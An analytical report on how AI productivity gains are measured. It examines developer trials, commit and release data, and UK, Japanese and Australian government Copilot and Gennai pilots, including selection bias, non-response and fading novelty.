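In the most famous laboratory experiment on GitHub Copilot, GitHub's researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server, and those with Copilot took about 55% less time (*Vibe Coding*). *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. It also reports that participants estimated their own gain at only about 35%, so on this task they underestimated how much AI had helped.

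*Vibe Coding* also describes the gain in the three company trials as roughly half the laboratory figure, but the laboratory figure measures time saved and the company figure measures tasks completed. Taking 55% less time, as in the laboratory, is equivalent to doing about 122% more tasks an hour. The company trials found 26% more tasks a week, about a fifth of the laboratory gain.

Much of this difference is easy to explain. Researchers usually choose a task that suits the tool, tell people to use it, and measure nothing else. In a job, people have to discover where the tool helps, and much of their week goes on other things. Suppose AI halves the time for tasks that fill a quarter of the week, and people remember to use it on two-thirds of those tasks. The saving across the week is

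$$0.5 \times 0.25 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 8\%.$$

A set task is also new to everyone. Building the web server required no knowledge of a company's old code or of colleagues' past decisions, and participants didn't need a colleague's approval once the code worked. On the job, the time these things take doesn't shrink just because one person writes code faster.

Laboratory results can still show what a tool does for a particular task when people actually use it, and a department that redesigns its work around the tool may eventually get closer to those results. But multiplying a laboratory percentage by a whole workforce's hours will almost certainly overstate the saving.

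### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

By late 2025, many programmers were unwilling to give up AI for half their work, which made a randomised trial much harder to run. METR's first trial had found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down. Its second trial (METR, 2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 of the original 16, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. By then many developers had adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a whole coding task and leave the developer to check the result.

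As before, developers described each task in advance, and chance decided whether they could use AI for it.

| Group | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were the most likely to be missing.

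Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

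An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take the same time by hand. AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 80% on the other four. The average saving is

$$\frac{6 \times 10\% + 4 \times 80\%}{10} = 38\%.$$

If she keeps the last four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%. Even with fair random assignment and accurate timing, that figure covers only the tasks on which AI helps least.

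Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the finished ones would make unaided work look quicker than it was.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because users often moved on to something else while an agent worked. Suppose a developer spends an hour on task B while an agent completes task A. If she records an hour for each task, she counts the same hour of her time twice. METR thought this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks, but it will matter more as people run more agents.

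METR (2026) separately analyzed 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly used one. METR's trials had people do one task at a time, so they may have missed the time saved by running several agents at once.

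Those multiples overstate productivity gains, and METR treats them as a rough upper limit. They cover only work done with the agent, including some that nobody would have done by hand. If someone spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings, the whole day's work goes only 2.5 times as fast. The language model also tended to overestimate how long the work would take by hand. When staff estimated their own speedup for a few days, all their estimates were lower than the model's.

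Developers' expectations about AI seem to contain some information, even though developers in METR's first trial were wrong about how much AI helped them and those who refused to join the second may have been too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second trial, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks that developers withheld from the trial followed the same pattern, including them would have raised the overall estimate.

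The case for a larger speedup since early 2025 is convincing, but the data can't show how much larger. METR calls its results only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### More code, fewer extra releases

A trial can time every task correctly without measuring the value of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and software releases by 30%.

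The researchers explain this with a "weak-link" model. People still have to decide what to build, check it and release it, so extra code soon piles up behind them. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for illustration, is

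$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 A^{-3} + \tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $Y$ is finished output, $A$ is the work that AI speeds up and $H$ is the remaining human work. All three start at 1. If $A$ rises by 180%, to 2.8, while $H$ stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of $A$ would raise it by only 26%.

Releases aren't a perfect measure of value either. A release can be a major improvement or an app that nobody uses, and Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in online stores but no increase in total use. Still, 30% more releases would be a large gain in most industries, though counting commits would have produced a figure six times as high.

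Extra code can also create work later. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes one study in which an AI assistant led to more contributions to open-source projects but also more coordination, and another in which developers worked faster at first but their code became more complex and stayed that way. A trial that ended after a few weeks would have measured the early speedup but missed most of the problems that followed.

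Office records have the same weakness. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) found that people who used Microsoft's AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks increased their actions in programs such as Word by 21.2%, relative to the change among other workers. More actions might mean more finished documents, or more corrections to bad drafts. The heavy users were not chosen at random, so some may have turned to AI because they had a lot to write.

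A change in email volume could mean that productivity rose or fell. A worker who sends fewer messages may be getting less done, or may have answered everyone's questions the first time.

### Results that are old when they appear

Careful trials take a long time to publish. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent that handled some of them. The trial lasted 17 days and covered 680,676 chats, but the paper on it, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, didn't appear until May 2026, more than a year and a half later.

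| Study | Fieldwork | AI tested | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2020–21 | Suggested replies from an early GPT model | 2023, and in a journal in 2025 |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–23 | Autocomplete for code | 2025 |
| Dillon and colleagues | 2023–24 | The first release of Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2025 |
| *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* | August 2024 | A customer service agent under human supervision | 2026 |
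| METR | From August 2025 | Coding tools of late 2025 | 2026 |
| Cruces and colleagues | September to November 2025 | An assistant based on GPT-4.1 | 2026 |

Older results probably understate what current tools can do, since AI has improved so much. But measured gains at work may not grow as fast as the technology improves, because checking and approval can still delay the work.

Surveys have the advantage that they can cover current tools. Technical workers told METR that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Those are guesses, and METR doubts their size, but a trial of 2023 software can't show how much changed between those dates. Governments often have to choose between good measurements of older tools and less reliable estimates for current ones.

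Some 2026 data suggest how quickly a trial can go out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the work of 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this measure, contributors completed more than 24 hours' worth of work on 1% of their working days in the last quarter of 2025, and on 8% in the second quarter of 2026. These people build AI tools for a living, and Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved. But most of the rise came after METR had finished recruiting for its second trial.

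As of December 2026, the strongest workplace evidence still comes from studies of tools from 2020 to 2024. It shows real gains, though often smaller than those in laboratory studies. Newer studies suggest that the gains have grown, at least in software, but don't establish by how much. None of them measured how the tools of late 2026 affect output in an ordinary government office.

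## Who joins a pilot, and how much does that change the result?

Even if everyone in a pilot timed their own work perfectly, their average time saving might not apply to the rest of the workforce. Only some offices host the pilot, only some of their staff get a licence, only some licence holders keep using the tool, and only some of those users answer the survey. AI enthusiasts are more likely to remain at each step. How much this distorts the result depends on whether enthusiasts also save more time than their colleagues would, which has rarely been checked.

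### Offices that go first

*Site selection bias* occurs when a programme's effect in a place is related to the chance that the place adopts or evaluates it. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied it in the Opower programme, which gave US households energy information to encourage them to use less. He had results from 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households, far more evidence than any government has about an office assistant. Yet predictions based on detailed data from the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101.

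Households were randomly chosen to get the information in each trial, so the estimate was sound for that site. But electricity companies in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Companies also started with households that used a lot of electricity, and the effect fell as they expanded the programme to everyone else.

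AI pilots may follow the same pattern. A ministry with a keen digital team is like the environmentalist area, and an office that writes reports all day is like the household with the large electricity bill. Starting with such offices is sensible because they probably have the most to gain, but offices that join later will then tend to gain less.

Adding more early sites doesn't solve the problem. The UK's cross-government Copilot experiment covered 12 organisations, but all were willing to take at least 1,000 licences. Adjusting for known differences between sites may not solve it either. A World Bank blog post on Allcott's research explains that a site may do well because it has closer social networks or more skilled people, and that evaluators can rarely measure every characteristic that matters.

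Japan's Digital Agency built the Gennai platform and tried it first on its own staff, who were probably more receptive to it than most government employees. Between May and July 2025, about 950 of the agency's 1,200 employees used Gennai, on average about 70 times each, or roughly once per working day (デジタル庁, 2025). According to デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), the agency planned to begin a trial with about 180,000 staff across government in May 2026.

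In a survey later that year, 74% of respondents had used Gennai at least occasionally, compared with about 80% of staff in the agency's own trial. The true drop may be much larger than these six or so percentage points, because the 80% covers everyone at the agency, while the 74% covers only people who answered a survey about Gennai, and someone who never uses a tool has little reason to answer questions about it.

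### Volunteers, nominees and their colleagues

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the UK's Jobcentres, gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025. They all worked in central offices, in areas such as policy, finance and digital services, and none worked in a Jobcentre.

The department gave out licences on a first-come, first-served basis to people who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, and managers often had a say. Early users also showed colleagues what Copilot could do, and one told interviewers that two of those colleagues had then applied for licences.

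The department knew that licence holders might be unusual, so it also surveyed staff without licences. It invited all 3,549 licence holders, and 1,716 answered (48%). It then invited 9,300 people without licences, chosen at random to match the licence holders' grades and business areas, and 2,535 answered (27%).

To see how well the two groups matched, the department used *Cramér's V*, a measure of how strongly two characteristics are related. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if one completely determines the other. When one of the characteristics has only two values, such as having a licence or not, the formula is

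$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the answers are from what they would be if the two groups had answered alike. For interest in Copilot, $\chi^2$ was 959. With about 4,150 usable answers, that gives a $V$ of 0.48.

The right-hand column of the table shows what each value would mean if two groups of equal size answered a yes/no question. For example, a $V$ of 0.48 would mean that 74% of one group and 26% of the other answered yes.

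| Characteristic | Cramér's V | Equivalent yes/no split |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.042 | 52% and 48% |
| Grade | 0.107 | 55% and 45% |
| Age | 0.142 | 57% and 43% |
| Job role | 0.160 | 58% and 42% |
| Earlier experience with AI | 0.338 | 67% and 33% |
| Initial interest in Copilot | 0.481 | 74% and 26% |

The department's comparison group had similar jobs and grades but much less interest in the tool. Random sampling couldn't have prevented this difference, because the keenest staff had already taken the licences.

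### Why the estimate nearly doubled

Staff without Copilot couldn't report how much time it saved them, so the department seems to have asked staff with and without it how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, and counted the difference as time saved. It then adjusted for more and more differences between the two groups.

| Differences the analysis allowed for | Estimated saving (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
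|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 to 12 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 | 9 to 14 |
| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 | 17 to 22 |
| The same, plus experience with AI tools | 19 | 17 to 22 |

Almost the whole increase comes from adjusting for interest in AI. This is surprising, because one would expect adjusting for enthusiasm to lower a tool's estimated benefit. The adjustment did lower the estimated effect on job satisfaction, from 0.67 to 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, and hardly changed the effect on how people rated the quality of their own work.

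The department's explanation is that staff who are keen on AI may already spend longer on some tasks, such as searching for information or polishing emails. If so, comparing keen licence holders with less keen colleagues hides part of the saving, and 19 minutes is closer to the truth than 10. Another reason to take this explanation seriously is that people with a lot of email and long reports to read have more cause to want an assistant. The department had also committed to the full set of adjustments before it collected any data, so it didn't pick the version with the biggest saving.

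Its measure of interest is weak because it relied on memory. In February 2025, when many licence holders had been using Copilot for months, the department asked them how interested they had been when they first heard about it. People who had come to like Copilot may have remembered wanting it more than they did. Their enthusiasm had grown, as half recalled having been extremely interested in getting a licence, while 77% were now extremely interested in keeping it. The gap suggests that people didn't simply report their current feelings as their old ones, but their memories could still have shifted partway towards how they felt now.

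A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose each extra point of interest goes with $\gamma$ more minutes spent on tasks, and using Copilot raised licence holders' memory of their initial interest by $\kappa$ points. If the true saving is $\tau$, the adjusted estimate will be

$$\hat{\tau} = \tau + \gamma\kappa.$$

The adjustment for interest added 8 minutes, from 11 to 19. If half the difference in remembered interest between the groups was already there before the trial and half came from using Copilot, then only 4 of those minutes belong in the estimate, and the saving is 15. If using Copilot produced the entire difference, the saving is back to 11. (This assumes that everyone's memory shifted by the same amount.)

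Nobody can tell from these surveys where the answer lies between 11 and 19, and other differences, such as motivation, could put it outside that range. The department warned that using Copilot might have changed people's answers about their earlier interest, and that self-selection might have led it to overestimate the benefits. A question about interest before anyone got a licence would have avoided the first problem.

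### Nineteen minutes of what?

The department's summary puts the saving at 19 minutes a day, and the press reported it that way. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reported that staff had "saved 19 minutes per day on average". But the detailed results suggest that the figure is an average for each of the eight tasks, not a total for the day.

| Task | Estimated saving (minutes a day) |
|---|---|
| Searching for information or research | 26 |
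| Writing emails | 25 |
| Summarising information or research | 24 |
| Producing or editing written materials | 20 |
| Scheduling meetings | 19 |
| Checking own writing | 17 |
| Data analysis or coding | 15 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 9 |

These add up to 155 minutes, and

$$\frac{155}{8} \approx 19.4.$$

The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The department defined its efficiency measure as a calculated average across the eight tasks. When analysts apply the same adjustments to the same people, the estimate for an average of several tasks equals the average of the separate estimates. If the department had analysed the total time spent on all eight tasks, it would have got about 155 minutes.

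That doesn't mean that staff really saved two hours and 35 minutes a day, which would be more than a third of the working day. The department also asked licence holders directly how much time Copilot had saved them per day in the past week. About 10% reported no saving, 27% reported less than 30 minutes, 33% reported 30 to 60 minutes, and 30% reported more than an hour. Suppose everyone in the lower groups saved the most that their answer allowed. For the average to reach 155 minutes, each person in the top group would have needed to save

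$$\frac{155 - 0.33 \times 60 - 0.27 \times 30}{0.30} \approx 424 \text{ minutes},$$

or about seven hours a day.

But the direct answers don't fit a daily total of 19 minutes either. Even if everyone saved the *least* that their answer allowed, the average would be

$$0.30 \times 60 + 0.33 \times 30 \approx 28 \text{ minutes}.$$

Using midpoints and counting the top group as 60 minutes, as the Government Digital Service did in its own Copilot survey, gives about 37.

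Part of the excess in the 155 minutes may be double counting. An official who reads a long report to write a summary of it could enter the same half-hour under searching, summarising and producing written materials. Differences between people's jobs may also have contributed. In the comparison, Copilot appears to save 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings but only 9 on transcribing and summarising them. Yet licence holders named meeting notes as one of their most common uses, and 85% rated the accuracy of Copilot's notes as good or very good. In the trade department's diaries, Copilot saved time on meeting notes, but scheduling took longer with it. A simpler explanation for the 19 minutes is that licence holders had jobs that involved arranging fewer meetings.

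The department also recorded each answer as the bottom of its time band, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. Someone who spends 29 minutes on email is therefore recorded as spending the same time as someone who spends 16, and 15 minutes less than someone who spends 31. These errors could make the estimate too high or too low.

So the 19 minutes can't be compared with the 26 minutes a day from the cross-government survey. Nor does it support the 9 to 21 minutes a day that the survey implies for the average licence holder, although it happens to fall within that range. The direct question is a better match for the 26 minutes, and it gives a higher figure of about 37 minutes. But if the 52% of licence holders who didn't answer saved nothing, the average across all licence holders was about 18 minutes. The non-respondents probably saved something, but those who answered were heavy users, with 65%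 using Copilot every day and another 30% every week.

### Who answered for Japan's 180,000 staff?

The Gennai survey shows how quickly a large rollout can be left with only a small group of regular users. Between 21 August and 18 September 2026, the Digital Agency collected online responses from 6,439 staff, including 3,972 in regional offices. It asked only those who used Gennai at least once a week how the platform had changed their working time.

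| Group | People | Share of 180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the trial | about 180,000 | 100% |
| Answered the survey | 6,439 | 3.6% |
| Used Gennai at least weekly, so answered about time | 3,078 | 1.7% |
| Reported saving at least an hour a week | about 1,670 | 0.9% |

The published saving of 1.83 hours (110 minutes) a week is an average over the 3,078 weekly users, a detail news readers could easily have missed. *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026), by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, reported that government employees had cut their working hours by an average of 110 minutes a week, and that over half of respondents had saved at least an hour. Those who saved at least an hour made up 54% of the weekly users, or 26% of everyone who answered. 日本時事新聞 pointed out that the figures covered only weekly users, and added that the published material didn't show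 how well the respondents represented all staff.

In some ways the form was better than the one behind the UK's 26-minute figure. People could report that Gennai had increased their working time, and 0.7% did. Another 34.6% chose "almost unchanged" and 10.2% didn't know. The agency counted both of these groups as saving nothing. The average still depends heavily on a few large answers. The 8.4% of weekly users who reported saving five hours or more account for 39% of the total saving.

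If the other respondents saved nothing, the average saving across everyone who answered was

$$1.83 \times \frac{3{,}078}{6{,}439} \approx 0.87 \text{ hours a week},$$

or about 52 minutes, less than half the published figure. The average across all 180,000 staff could be lower still if people who ignored the survey also tended to ignore Gennai. The agency doesn't need to guess about this, because it has a dashboard that shows how much each organisation uses the platform. It could compare the respondents' use with everybody else's.

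The difference between 110 and 52 minutes will soon affect budgets. デジタル庁's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026) sets out a plan for full use from the 2027 financial year, in which the ministries that use Gennai budget for it. A ministry that multiplied 110 minutes by its whole headcount would assume that every employee used the platform as much as the weekly users do.

Some of the others may become weekly users, though. The agency asked the 3,361 respondents who rarely or never used Gennai why, and they could choose more than one reason. The most common, chosen by 1,166 people, was that they didn't know how to use it, which training might fix. Respondents also said that they saw no need for it in their work (925) or already used a different AI service regularly (994). Those 994 may already be saving plenty of time with AI, so switching to Gennai might save them little more.

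Local government surveys have used the same narrow base. Chiba Prefecture's August 2023 survey, *生成AIの利用状況に関する全庁アンケート結果*, received answers from 424 staff, of whom 158 had used generative AI at work during a trial. Only those 158 said whether it had made their work more efficient. About 67% of them felt that it had, at least somewhat, and they made up 25% of everyone who answered the survey.

### When selection matters less, or hides a gain

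*Limitations of econometric evaluation of nonrandomized residential energy efficiency programs* argues that selection bias is unavoidable in opt-in programmes because participants choose to join. But the bias may be small, and it doesn't always inflate the result.

At the Department for Business and Trade, volunteers and randomly chosen staff were about equally satisfied with Copilot. If volunteers' enthusiasm had driven the favourable results, they should have been more satisfied than colleagues who hadn't asked for it. This is a good reason not to dismiss a pilot just because people volunteered. Still, equally satisfied groups can save different amounts of time. The randomly chosen staff also decided how much to use Copilot and whether to answer questions about it, so those who answered may have been fairly keen too.

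People with a lot to gain can also be missing from a study, like the programmers who refused to join METR's second trial. In an office pilot, such people may be too busy to learn a new tool. One licence holder at the Department for Work and Pensions described most of the working day as "frantic" and didn't always have time to play with Copilot, but would have been "gutted" to lose it. Colleagues with even less time may not have applied for a licence.

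The department's Jobcentre staff may gain less from a writing assistant than its central staff if they spend most of the day talking to people, or more if they have to write up every conversation. Adjusting the results for grade, age or interest can't show whether they would gain more or less, because nobody in a Jobcentre took part in the pilot.

### From 400 keen users to 10,000 staff

Suppose a department of 10,000 people runs a pilot in its head office, where 4,000 of them work. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and everyone reports their saving accurately.) A quarter of the head office staff volunteer, so the department gives out 1,000 licences. By the end, 300 people have stopped using the tool and save nothing. Of the 700 who still use it, 400 answer the survey and save an average of 30 minutes a day. The other 300 users don't answer, use the tool less and save an average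 of 20 minutes a day.

The average saving per licence is therefore

$$\frac{400 \times 30 + 300 \times 20 + 300 \times 0}{1{,}000} = 18 \text{ minutes}.$$

The 3,000 people in the head office who didn't volunteer would save 8 minutes each if they had the tool. The 6,000 people in local offices, who have less to write, would save 5 minutes each.

| Group | People | Average saving (minutes a day) | Total if applied to all 10,000 staff (hours a day) |
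|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 400 | 30 | 5,000 |
| Still using the tool | 700 | 25.7 | 4,286 |
| All licence holders | 1,000 | 18 | 3,000 |
| Everyone in the head office | 4,000 | 10.5 | 1,750 |
| The whole department | 10,000 | 7.2 | 1,200 |

A finance official who multiplied the survey result by the headcount would expect a gain of 5,000 hours a day and get 1,200, even though nobody exaggerated. Correcting for non-response alone would still leave the forecast two and a half times too high, because most of the remaining error comes from who volunteered and which office hosted the pilot.

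However, the department may not need the average for all 10,000 staff. If it is only deciding whether to renew the 1,000 existing licences, the right figure is 18 minutes, and it doesn't matter that volunteers are unusual. It could do even better by taking back the 300 licences nobody uses.

To decide whether to expand, the department needs to know how much time the *next* group of people would save. Suppose a licence pays for itself if it saves 6 minutes a day. Licences for all 10,000 staff would look worthwhile, because the average saving would be 7.2 minutes. But the 6,000 staff in local offices would save only 5 minutes each, so their licences would cost more than they were worth. The department should expand only to the rest of the head office.

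If local staff instead spent half the day writing case notes and saved 40 minutes rather than 5, the average for the whole department would be 28.2 minutes, close to the 30 from the survey. The department should then have started with the local offices, but the head-office pilot would have produced the same results in both cases.

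## Do gains reported in the first months last?

The UK's cross-government Copilot trial lasted three months, but a department that buys licences will probably keep them for years. Even if staff report their savings accurately in month three, those savings may later shrink or grow.

Staff may use a tool heavily because it is new, then lose interest as they find out what it can't do. They may make a special effort while researchers are studying them and stop when the study ends. Or they may save little time at first and more as they learn. The table illustrates each pattern with invented numbers.

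| Actual saving in minutes a day (invented) | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty fades | 33 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| The study ends after month 3 | 24 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Staff learn | 14 | 24 | 32 | 38 |

In month three, staff would truthfully report 24 minutes in all three cases. After a year, a department that budgeted for 24 minutes would be getting less than 12 if novelty had faded, and more than 36 if staff had learned.

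An extra survey in month one would help distinguish novelty from learning, but even repeated averages can mislead. If half the staff lost interest and the other half learned, the average saving would be 23.5 minutes in month one, 24 in month three, and 24.5 in months six and twelve. The department would see a steady gain even though half its licences were becoming much less useful.

Companies that test changes to their websites face a similar problem, because regular visitors may click a new button out of curiosity. Analysts can check for this by looking separately at new visitors, who never saw the old page. In a pilot, evaluators could compare staff who got their licences at different times but answered the survey in the same month.

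### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

The Hawthorne effect is named after a factory near Chicago where Western Electric made telephone equipment. Between 1924 and 1927, researchers there varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled switches and wound coils of wire, and recorded how much the women produced. According to the legend, output rose after every change, even a return to poor light, because the women were responding to the attention.

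Nobody had properly analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and experts thought the records no longer existed. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) analysed copies they had found in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and did not find the famous pattern of output rising whenever the lighting changed. The factory changed the lights on Sundays, when it was closed, and output jumped on the Monday, but it jumped in the same way on Mondays when nobody had touched the lights, because output was always very low on Saturdays.

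The first year's results fit the legend better. Output rose to about 10% above its starting level, then fell when the experiments paused for the summer. The next year, the researchers changed the lighting in only one of the three rooms, but output rose in all three. It fell in all three the following summer, so the season probably explains the falls better than the pause in the experiments.

Levitt and List found weak signs of an observer effect. Output was 3 to 4% higher during the experiments than before them, but this difference disappeared when they allowed for month-to-month changes in each room. The women also responded more to changes in artificial light than to changes in daylight, as one would expect if they were reacting to the researchers, but a typical change in artificial light altered output by less than 1%.

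Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that people always work harder when someone studies them, but they can't ignore the possibility, because even a small effect would matter in an AI pilot. For a UK civil servant, 3% of the working day is about 13 minutes, half the reported saving of 26 minutes. Being studied would add to that saving only if it led people to save more time *with Copilot*, for example by trying it on more tasks. A comparison group that knows it is in a study helps to remove both general effects of observation and seasonal changes from the estimate.

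### Was it Christmas, or had people lost interest?

Christmas might have affected Copilot use in the UK trial much as summer affected output at Hawthorne. The share of licence holders counted as active users reached 83% as licences went out in October, then stayed at around 80%. But use in Word ended the trial 5% below its peak, and use in Outlook 10% below. The Government Digital Service thought the usage figures reflected the festive period and some licences arriving late.

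Christmas explains less of the fall than one might expect, because Microsoft's dashboard counts anyone who used Copilot in the previous 30 days as active. An official who last used Copilot in Outlook on 10 December and went on holiday on 20 December would still count as active there on 31 December. The same definition can also hide a loss of interest, since someone who went from using Copilot every day to using it once a month would still count as active.

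Daily figures are more useful. At the Department for Business and Trade, the share of licence holders using Copilot on a given day peaked at 50% in the second week and averaged 30% over all the pilot's working days. The timing of the peak is better evidence of a decline than its size, because Christmas can't explain why use never returned to that level in November. The gap between the two figures proves little by itself, since a peak is always above the average.

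Microsoft's six-month randomised trial gives clearer evidence because its software tracked use every week. Dillon and colleagues found that weekly use peaked at 55% of licence holders when they first got access, then settled at around 37% in the last two months. The researchers attributed the early peak to curiosity and to the introductory training some companies offered. The companies joined at different times, so a single holiday period can't explain the fall.

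If every user saved the same amount of time throughout, a fall in use from 55% to 37% would cut the average saving per licence by about a third. The average saving probably fell by less, since people who gave up on Copilot had probably been saving less time than those who kept using it. The steady use at the end suggests that most of the novelty had worn off by then. A survey in the sixth month would therefore probably be a better guide to lasting savings than one in the first.

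### Australia's whole-of-government trial

The Australian government trialled Copilot from January to June 2024. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), the trial involved nearly 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. Staff nominated themselves or their agencies chose them. The evaluators ran interviews, focus groups and three surveys of participants, and relied on staff to estimate their own savings.

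The surveys don't give a clean comparison of before and after. The "pre-use" survey opened on 29 February, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's methods appendix, *Appendix B*. Some agencies had received licences as early as 1 January, so some people may already have been using Copilot when they stated their expectations. Other agencies didn't get licences until 1 April, which left their staff three months at most to use it. Responses also fell from 1,556 in the first survey to 831 in the last, and only 330 people answered both.

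Among those 330, optimism about Copilot rose slightly, to 77%, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Employee-related outcomes* shows that most of their beliefs about what it could do for them weakened. Belief that Copilot would reduce time spent on email fell by 32%, and belief that it would let people attend fewer meetings fell by 54%. Only the belief that it improved the quality of their work strengthened, and that increase was small.

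People can evidently still like a tool that does less than they had hoped. In the final survey, 86% wanted to keep using Copilot, although only 32% used it daily, 46% used it a few times a week, and 21% a few times a month. Some of the least frequent users had stopped after a poor first experience, or because checking and editing took longer than doing the work themselves. Others lacked confidence and couldn't find time for training. People in the focus groups often forgot Copilot was there.

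The final survey asked how many hours a day Copilot saved on each of nine activities. The table combines the answers, from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity*, with the share of people who said Copilot added time.

| Activity | Average reported saving (hours a day) | Said Copilot added time |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising information | 1.03 | 3% |
| Preparing a first draft | 0.99 | 3% |
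| Preparing meeting minutes | 0.94 | – |
| Searching for information | 0.76 | 3% |
| Preliminary data analysis | 0.59 | 6% |
| Preparing slides | 0.59 | 7% |
| Writing or reviewing code | 0.50 | 6% |
| Digital communication outside meetings | 0.49 | 3% |
| Attending meetings | 0.37 | 4% |

The savings reported for each activity can't all be daily averages. Multiplying each figure by the number of people who answered for that activity, then dividing the total by the 831 people surveyed, gives about 4.9 hours per person per day. Yet two-thirds of respondents didn't use Copilot every day. People probably answered for days on which they did the activity, and they may have counted the same saving under more than one activity. The Digital Transformation Agency warned that the figures were probably an upper bound, because they assumed that staff did these tasks every day.

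Few people said Copilot had slowed them down, but checking its output reduced the time saved for many others. Staff almost always had to edit its drafts, and some read entire documents to look for invented facts. In one department's survey halfway through the trial, 60% said they had to make a moderate to significant number of edits.

Time savings could rise or fall as officials change how much they check Copilot's output. An official who finds a made-up fact in it may check everything more carefully from then on. One who learns which tasks Copilot does well can check less, or stop using it for other tasks.

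### Fourteen weeks at the Australian Treasury

The Australian Treasury joined the trial late to avoid disrupting work on the May budget. It gave Copilot to 218 staff who had applied to take part, from 20 May to 23 August 2024. It surveyed them before and after the trial, with five short "pulse" surveys in between. The table, from the Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), covers the 100 people whose before and after answers could be matched.

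| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot will speed up, or has sped up, my tasks | 85% | 49% |
| I feel at least fairly competent with Copilot | 30% | 48% |
| I feel negative about using Copilot at the Treasury | 0% | 21% |

Staff were becoming both more disappointed and more skilled. The pulse surveys show a similar split. The share of respondents who used Copilot less than once a week or never rose from 24% in the second survey to 29%, 38% and finally 40%, while the share who used it at least four or five times a week stayed between 26% and 31%. The group in between shrank from nearly half of respondents to about a third.

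Reported benefits rose as use fell. In the first pulse survey, 45% said Copilot had improved the way they worked, and that share tended to increase in later surveys, reaching as much as 69%. Regular users may have been getting better at using it, but disappointed users may also have stopped answering. The response rate fell from 57% in the second survey to 30% in the fifth, and the trial's coordinators had noticed that people with bad experiences tended to drop out of contact. If those people had kept answering, the surveys would probably have shown a larger fall in use and a smaller rise in benefits.

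The Treasury also surveyed 49 managers of people in the trial. Of these, 59% saw no effect on their team's efficiency and 80% saw no effect on how promptly the team finished work. In the whole-of-government survey, about 65% of managers thought Copilot had improved their team's efficiency and quality. Those managers were in the trial themselves, so their enthusiasm may have influenced how they saw their teams.

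Some press coverage made the Treasury's results look worse than they were. TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government* reported that 59% of staff had found little or no use for Copilot. Those staff had said it helped them with 0 to 25% of their weekly workload. Someone who did a fifth of her work more effectively would be in that group, and many employers would be very pleased with that result.

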